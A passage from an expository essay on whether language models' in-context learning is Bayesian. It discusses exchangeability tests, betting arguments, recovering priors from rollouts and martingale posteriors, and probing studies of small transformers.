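Falck and colleagues told the models that the flips were independent and identically distributed. Chlon and colleagues say their coin prompts listed the allowed symbols, but do not mention including such a statement. A model that receives only a string of 1s and 0s has no particular reason to treat it as coin flips. A wider prior is therefore a better defence of GPT-4o mini's order effects than of the failures that Falck and colleagues found.

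Even if the prompt states that the flips are independent, a Bayesian treats the statement as evidence and may doubt it. Suppose the Bayesian with the alternating hypothesis thinks the statement is 99 times as likely to accompany a real coin as an alternating source. After reading it and seeing 010101, she gives probability 0.46 to the next flip being 1, compared with 0.06 without the statement. But after 20 strictly alternating flips, she would conclude that the statement was false.

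So a tester can run the same shuffles with and without a statement that the flips are independent. If a model's order effects come from reasonable doubt about the source, they should shrink when the statement is included. If they stay the same, the model is not using relevant information. This could easily happen, since Gupta and colleagues found that even stating a coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction tuning.

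The tester can also state that the observations appear in random order. This helps because shuffling destroys the information in the order, whatever the source is. The Bayesian with the alternating hypothesis would then give a 1 probability 0.50 after both 010101 and 000111. She would still believe that the source may alternate, but she could learn nothing about it from the listed order. If a model accepts that the list is shuffled and its predictions still depend on the listed order, no prior over sources makes those predictions Bayesian.

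### Two prices for one bet

Like de Finetti, Ramsey (1931) argued in *Truth and probability* that a bettor who breaks the laws of probability can have a "book" made against them, which means they lose whatever happens. A similar argument applies to a predictor that accepts that order is irrelevant but makes predictions that depend on it.

Suppose six draws with replacement from an urn have produced three white balls and three black ones. A betting system uses a model's probabilities as its prices and trades tickets that pay 10 euros if the next ball is white. When the prompt lists the draws in one order, the model gives white a probability of 0.4, so the system sells a ticket for 4 euros. When the prompt lists the same draws in another order, the probability is 0.6, so the system buys the ticket back for 6 euros and loses 2 euros whatever the color of the next ball.

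The Bayesian who suspects alternation can avoid this loss. She treats 010101 and 000111 as different evidence, and only one of them can be a true record of the draws, so an opponent would have to lie about the order at least once to get both of her prices. But if she accepts that the urn's composition is fixed and that each drawn ball goes back in, both lists give her the same information about the next ball, and she has no reason to charge two prices.

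In another version, the opponent places every bet before the first draw, so nobody can misreport anything. Take the predictor that always gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol. It gives the sequence 110 probability 1/9 and 101 probability 1/18, so its prices for tickets that pay 18 euros if the sequence occurs are 2 euros and 1 euro. An opponent sells the system a ticket on 110 for 2 euros and buys one on 101 from it for 1 euro. If the system also accepts that the two sequences are equally likely, it should be willing to swap one ticket for the other at no charge. The bets then cancel, and the opponent has gained 1 euro.

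The loss occurs because the predictor's prices conflict with its treatment of order as irrelevant. If the predictor doesn't treat order as irrelevant, there is no conflict, because the chain rule makes its prices consistent with each other.

### Which hypothesis does a failure refute?

A clear violation refutes the hypothesis that a model's predictions for the kind of prompt tested come from a prior over i.i.d. sources. This holds regardless of the prompt's content or the cause of the violation.

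If a model is told that the data are i.i.d., a failure also counts against the hypothesis that it both accepts this and updates correctly, but the test can't show which part is false. The model might discount the statement and then reason perfectly about a source with memory, or it might accept the statement and fail to ignore the order. Falck and colleagues' results count against this combined hypothesis for the older models they tested, but their claim to have falsified the hypothesis "that ICL in LLMs is Bayesian" is much broader.

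The results do not directly refute Xie and colleagues' proposal that in-context learning is inference about a hidden concept. In their model, the examples in a prompt are dependent even when the concept is known, so the model's predictions need not be exchangeable. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that Xie and colleagues' further assumptions make the model behave much like one that treats the examples as i.i.d. Small order effects are therefore compatible with the proposal, but large ones that persist as the number of examples grows would count against those further assumptions, which Xie and colleagues needed to prove that the model learns efficiently from its prompt.

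## If a model passes, is it doing Bayesian inference?

A model that passes makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over i.i.d. sources. But that prior might leave nothing to learn from the context, or it might fit real data poorly. The model might also reach its predictions without computing a posterior.

### A prior that leaves nothing to learn

A predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 to a 1 passes but learns nothing. Its prior puts all its weight on a fair coin, so no evidence can shift weight to other coins. A language model that ignored the examples in its prompt would also pass a shuffling test.

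If we already know that a predictor of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, its reaction to the first item shows whether it learns. With $\pi$ as the prior, a single 1 changes the prediction by

$$p(1 \mid 1) - p(1) = \frac{p(11) - p(1)^2}{p(1)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)}{p(1)}$$

Under Laplace's rule, a first 1 raises the predicted probability of another 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. The increase is the prior variance divided by the prior mean, (1/12)/(1/2) = 1/6. It is zero only if the prior has no variance, so if an exchangeable predictor's probability of a 1 doesn't change after a first 1, it won't change after any other data.

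A predictor can also learn too slowly for the learning to matter. With a Beta(1000, 1000) prior, a hundred heads in a row raise the probability of another head only from 0.5 to 0.524. Testing for in-context learning therefore also requires checking that the predictions improve as the prompt gets longer.

### A prior that fits the world badly

Suppose a predictor's prior is uniform between 0 and 1/2, so it rules out every coin that favours heads. After $n$ heads in a row, it gives another head probability

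$$\frac{n+1}{2(n+2)}$$

which is 0.458 after ten heads and 0.4995 after a thousand. It still meets the order, swap and martingale conditions after every history. Data can correct a milder bias, such as the preference for heads that Gupta and colleagues found, provided the prior gives some weight to the region around the true value.

Tests of exchangeability compare a model's predictions only with each other, so they can't distinguish a good prior from a bad one. Judging the prior requires comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

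### Working out the prior from exact probabilities

As explained earlier, the probabilities of unbroken runs of 1s determine an exchangeable predictor's prior. The probability of $k$ ones in a row is called the prior's $k$th moment, and a tester can get it by multiplying the model's predictions along the run. Different priors give different lists of moments:

| Prior over the coin's bias | One 1 | Two 1s | Three 1s | Four 1s |
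|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| All weight on 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Half on 0.211, half on 0.789 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.194 |

Only the uniform prior gives the complete list 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, but other priors can share its first few entries. The last prior in the table allows only two coins, yet it agrees with the uniform prior on the probabilities of runs of up to three heads. The two priors therefore give identical predictions after every history of up to two tosses. They first differ after three heads, when the uniform prior gives a fourth head probability 0.800 and the two-coin prior gives it 0.778.

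Reconstructing the shape of a prior from its moments also magnifies small errors. To get the probability of ten 1s in twenty tosses from runs alone, we add and subtract moments multiplied by numbers as large as 46 million. An error of one hundred-millionth in a single moment can change the answer by almost 0.5, while the correct value under the uniform prior is 0.048.

A safer method is to score one sequence for each possible count of 1s and multiply its probability by the number of sequences with that count. For 50 tosses this takes 51 sequences and gives a histogram of the prior, slightly blurred because even a long sequence doesn't determine the bias exactly. Under the uniform prior, every count gets 1/51. If the model is exchangeable, the results must add up to 1, so the total is also a check. For the predictor that gives probability 2/3 to a repeat, scoring three-toss sequences with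 the 1s first gives a total of 10/9.

### Sampling the prior with rollouts

Rollouts are a more general method and work even without access to the model's probabilities. If the model is exchangeable, the proportions of 1s in long rollouts from an empty prompt are samples from its prior. If the rollouts start from a non-empty prompt, the proportions are samples from the posterior given that prompt.

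Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, built a theory of statistics on this idea. They argue that we are uncertain about a parameter because we haven't seen all the data. Someone who had seen every toss of a coin would know its bias, so uncertainty about the bias is uncertainty about the missing tosses. Their procedure, predictive resampling, draws the next observation from the current prediction, updates the prediction as if that observation were real, and repeats until the quantity of interest converges. The values from many runs form a distribution for that quantity, which they call the martingale posterior.

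If the predictions come from a prior over i.i.d. sources, this distribution is the ordinary posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the argument to Joseph Doob in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate it with ten numbers from a bell curve whose mean is unknown. The exact posterior for the mean is centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.30. In each of many simulations, they extended the data with 1,000 simulated numbers, and the final estimates had almost the same distribution as the exact posterior.

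The procedure doesn't need a prior. A statistician can directly write down a rule for predicting the next observation, and the martingale condition is enough to make the simulated data converge to a limit whose average equals the current prediction. Fong and colleagues accept losing exchangeability and the usual consistency of Bayesian updating. A martingale posterior may therefore not come from any prior, even though it looks like an ordinary posterior when plotted.

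### What small trained networks believe

Aswadi and colleagues used this kind of sampling in July 2026 to find out which priors small transformers had learned. They call it predictive Monte Carlo and credit it to Fortini and Petrone. The networks were Bayes-filtered transformers, so the researchers knew which prior had generated the training data.

They trained one network on coins with uniformly distributed biases and generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each. The proportions of 1s closely followed the uniform prior when the prompt was empty, and the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28), when the prompt contained five 1s and 27 0s. Cutting the rollouts off at 450 flips matters little here, since a perfect predictor's proportions would have a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the exact posterior.

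In three other experiments, they trained the networks on a limited number of tasks. One used urns with balls of 12 colours, another linear relationships with eight input variables, and the third Markov chains on ten symbols. For the Markov chains, they recorded how often each symbol followed every other symbol in a rollout, because the prior there is over tables of transition probabilities.

With only eight urns in training, the recovered prior was concentrated on those eight urns. A network like this can be almost perfectly exchangeable and still have a poor prior for a ninth urn. The priors of the networks trained on eight linear relationships and on four Markov chains also matched their training tasks, though less clearly for the Markov chains.

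As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posteriors moved towards those of a Bayesian whose prior covers all possible tasks, even though a prior limited to the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. With 32 urns or 32 linear relationships, the networks first came close to the posterior from the broader prior, then moved towards the posterior from the narrower one as training continued. A network's implicit prior can therefore change during training while the data-generating process stays the same.

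The method was less informative when Aswadi and colleagues took a network trained on eight linear relationships and prompted it with data from a new one. The recovered posterior matched neither the narrow Bayesian's nor the broad Bayesian's. They couldn't tell whether the network had some other posterior or the method's conditions had failed. Feder and Urbanke describe a similar 2024 finding by Panwar and colleagues, whose transformers tracked Bayesian predictions on the kinds of functions in their training data but sometimes departed from them on other kinds.

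### Why average predictions can hide the posterior

Aswadi and colleagues argue that researchers should compare posteriors as well as predictions, because quite different posteriors can give the same average prediction. Their example is a linear relationship with two unknown coefficients, $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ plus noise. The only observation has both inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1, which suggests that the coefficients add up to about 1.

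Under a bell-curve prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that makes one of the coefficients likely to be zero, the posterior has the same average but two peaks, one near (1, 0) and the other near (0, 1). If the next inputs are 1 and −1, the output depends on $w_1 - w_2$. Both posteriors give an average prediction of 0, but the first makes values near 0 the most likely, while the second makes values near 1 or −1 the most likely.

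For coins and urns, the full distribution of the next item depends only on the posterior's average, so a single prediction, however precisely measured, can't distinguish two posteriors with the same average. In the urn experiment, the rollouts showed the shift from the narrow to the broad posterior, but the comparison of predictions over prompts of 16 balls did not.

However, Aswadi and colleagues' statement that "distinct priors and posteriors can produce identical predictions" is too strong if it is meant to cover the whole predictive rule. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable predictor's full set of predictions fits exactly one prior. Their own method uses only next-item predictions, and it works because it follows them along many long continuations, where the differences between posteriors eventually appear.

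### What rollouts return when exchangeability fails

Rollouts always produce a histogram, whether or not the model has a prior. For the rule that averages Laplace's rule with 1/2, the proportion of 1s in rollouts from an empty prompt has a standard deviation of 0.097 after 100 items, 0.054 after 450 and 0.014 after 10,000. A tester who stopped after 100 items could mistake this spread for a reasonable prior over the coin's bias, but it shrinks toward zero as the rollouts get longer. Under Laplace's rule, the standard deviation stays near 0.29 at all these lengths, so comparing rollouts of different lengths is a simple precaution against this mistake.

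Stable histograms can mislead too. The smoothing rule's long rollouts settle into almost all 0s or almost all 1s. Half of them end in 1s when the prompt is empty, and 60% do after a single 1. Updating the first histogram on that 1 by Bayes' rule would raise the share to 100%, so the histogram can't be a real prior.

This suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the training prior. A tester can estimate a prior from empty-prompt rollouts, update it by Bayes' rule for a given prompt, and compare the result with rollouts from that prompt. A clear mismatch that persists in longer rollouts would show that the model is not exchangeable. Aswadi and colleagues did not directly verify the conditions for their method, but relied on agreement with known priors and posteriors. They say it is unknown whether the method works for large language models.

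### Looking for a posterior inside the network

None of these methods can distinguish a Pólya urn from a person who updates a prior, so researchers have also looked inside networks. In an early attempt, *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for the topics of a document. They used a standard topic model, in which a document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a probability distribution over words. Given the mixture, the words are i.i.d., so their order doesn't matter. Order does matter in real text, but a document's topics depend on it much less than its grammar does.

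They first trained a small transformer on artificial documents from a topic model with five topics. To recover each document's topic mixture, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations. In the easiest setting, the probe identified the main topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87% for a fitted topic model. A classifier trained directly on the individual words, without a language model, reached 85.8%, so the probe's success could have come from the words alone.

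To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on documents from a different topic model. Probes on a transformer did well only when the documents came from the topic model it was trained on, which suggests that the transformers had learned something about the topics. On Wikipedia articles sorted into 20 topics, a probe on GPT-2 agreed with the topic model's main topic 86.7% of the time. A probe on a randomly initialised GPT-2 agreed 58.1% of the time, so a good part of the information was available without training GPT-2.

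The probes recovered one mixture per document, roughly the topic model's best guess, but a posterior also includes the uncertainty around that guess. Aswadi and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on hidden Markov models and found that a linear probe could recover the full posterior over the hidden states. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

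### How small transformers carry out updates

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, looked for the Bayesian computation itself. In one task, each sequence used a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, far too many to memorise. The network saw some of the pairs and predicted the output for a new input. A Bayesian would give equal probability to every output not yet used, and the network's uncertainty matched the exact Bayesian value to within 0.003 bits on average.

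In another task, the network had to track the hidden state of a five-state hidden Markov model, given the model's probabilities at the start of the sequence. Order matters in that task, so the network's success is evidence of Bayesian prediction with a wider prior, not of exchangeability.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a computation in stages, based on measurements inside the networks. The first layer gives each possible input a nearly separate direction in the network's internal space. Over the middle layers, attention narrows to the possibilities still consistent with the evidence. The last layers make the probabilities more precise. Removing any one layer from the network for the mapping task increased its error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important.

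These results show that the predictions depend on those parts, but removing a layer would disrupt almost any computation, Bayesian or not. In the mapping task, the network can make its predictions by keeping track of the unused outputs, without representing probabilities for all the mappings.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained other types of network on the same tasks. Mamba carries forward a running summary instead of looking back at earlier tokens, and an LSTM is an older design that also keeps a running summary. The table gives each network's average error in its uncertainty, in bits:

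| Network | One-to-one mapping | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |

On the mapping task, three designs that work differently internally made almost the same predictions. The LSTM did well on that task but not on the hidden-state task, so even near-perfect agreement on one task is weak evidence of what a network will do on another.

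Other work looks for a running total of evidence. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies sequences whose tokens depend on a hidden variable with two values. If each token matches that variable with probability 0.8, it should move the log-odds up or down by log 4, and two conflicting tokens should cancel. The paper reports that small transformers track the log-odds using the same mechanism across contexts. Memorised answers would explain this shared mechanism less easily than they would explain accuracy in a single context.

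Computations other than Bayesian inference can produce Bayesian predictions. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that, in linear regression, attention can carry out a form of gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. Suppose $y = wx$ plus noise with variance 0.25, the prior for $w$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The posterior mean of $w$ is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty of $0.25w^2$ also ends at 0.8, without representing other values of $w$ as possible.

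### What should "Bayesian" mean?

On one view, a predictor is Bayesian if it predicts as a Bayesian would, and there is nothing more to find out. Fong and colleagues report that de Finetti regarded parameters as "metaphysical" and wanted probabilities only for things that people can observe. Fortini and Petrone likewise treat a parameter as a tool for getting from past observations to predictions. Ye and colleagues call parameters "fictitious" and conclude that next-item probabilities are enough to define a Bayesian model. They describe their main observation as tautological, and I think that is right for exchangeable predictors, because the theorem supplies the prior and the chain rule gives the updates.

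The way we judge people supports this view. A statistician who applies Laplace's rule from memory computes no integral and may not even think of a prior, but her prediction is still Bayesian. But by the same standard, the Pólya urn is Bayesian too. Fortini and Petrone can answer that exchangeability describes how an agent uses information, and an urn isn't an agent. Applying their account to a language model then requires assuming that its output probabilities are something like an agent's judgements, and no test of those outputs can establish that.

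The other view requires a posterior inside the system, in a form that changes with the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes and that determines the predictions. People who hold this view can still disagree about what counts as representing a posterior. Imagine some computer programs that predict coin flips as Laplace's rule does:

- One stores a weight for each of a thousand possible biases and reweights them after every flip.
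- Another keeps only the numbers of heads and tails and puts them into the formula $(s+1)/(n+2)$.
- A third looks up the answer in a table of all 2.1 million histories of up to 20 flips.

The program with a thousand weights has a posterior in the plainest sense, up to a small rounding error. The lookup table doesn't update anything. The program with two counts is harder to classify, because the counts determine the posterior exactly but the uniform prior is present only as the 1 and the 2 in the formula. A small network trained on coin flips may well work this way, since it needs nothing more to predict perfectly.

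The choice of definition matters when we want to predict what a model will do outside the tests. The lookup table can predict the 21st flip but not the 22nd. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar contrast in the hidden-state task when they trained a variant of their transformer with no attention in its top two layers. Its average error was 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps. At 50 steps, its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full network.

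A more direct test of mechanism would replace a network's internal state after one history with its state after a second history. If that state holds the posterior, the network's later predictions should match what Bayes' rule gives for the second history.
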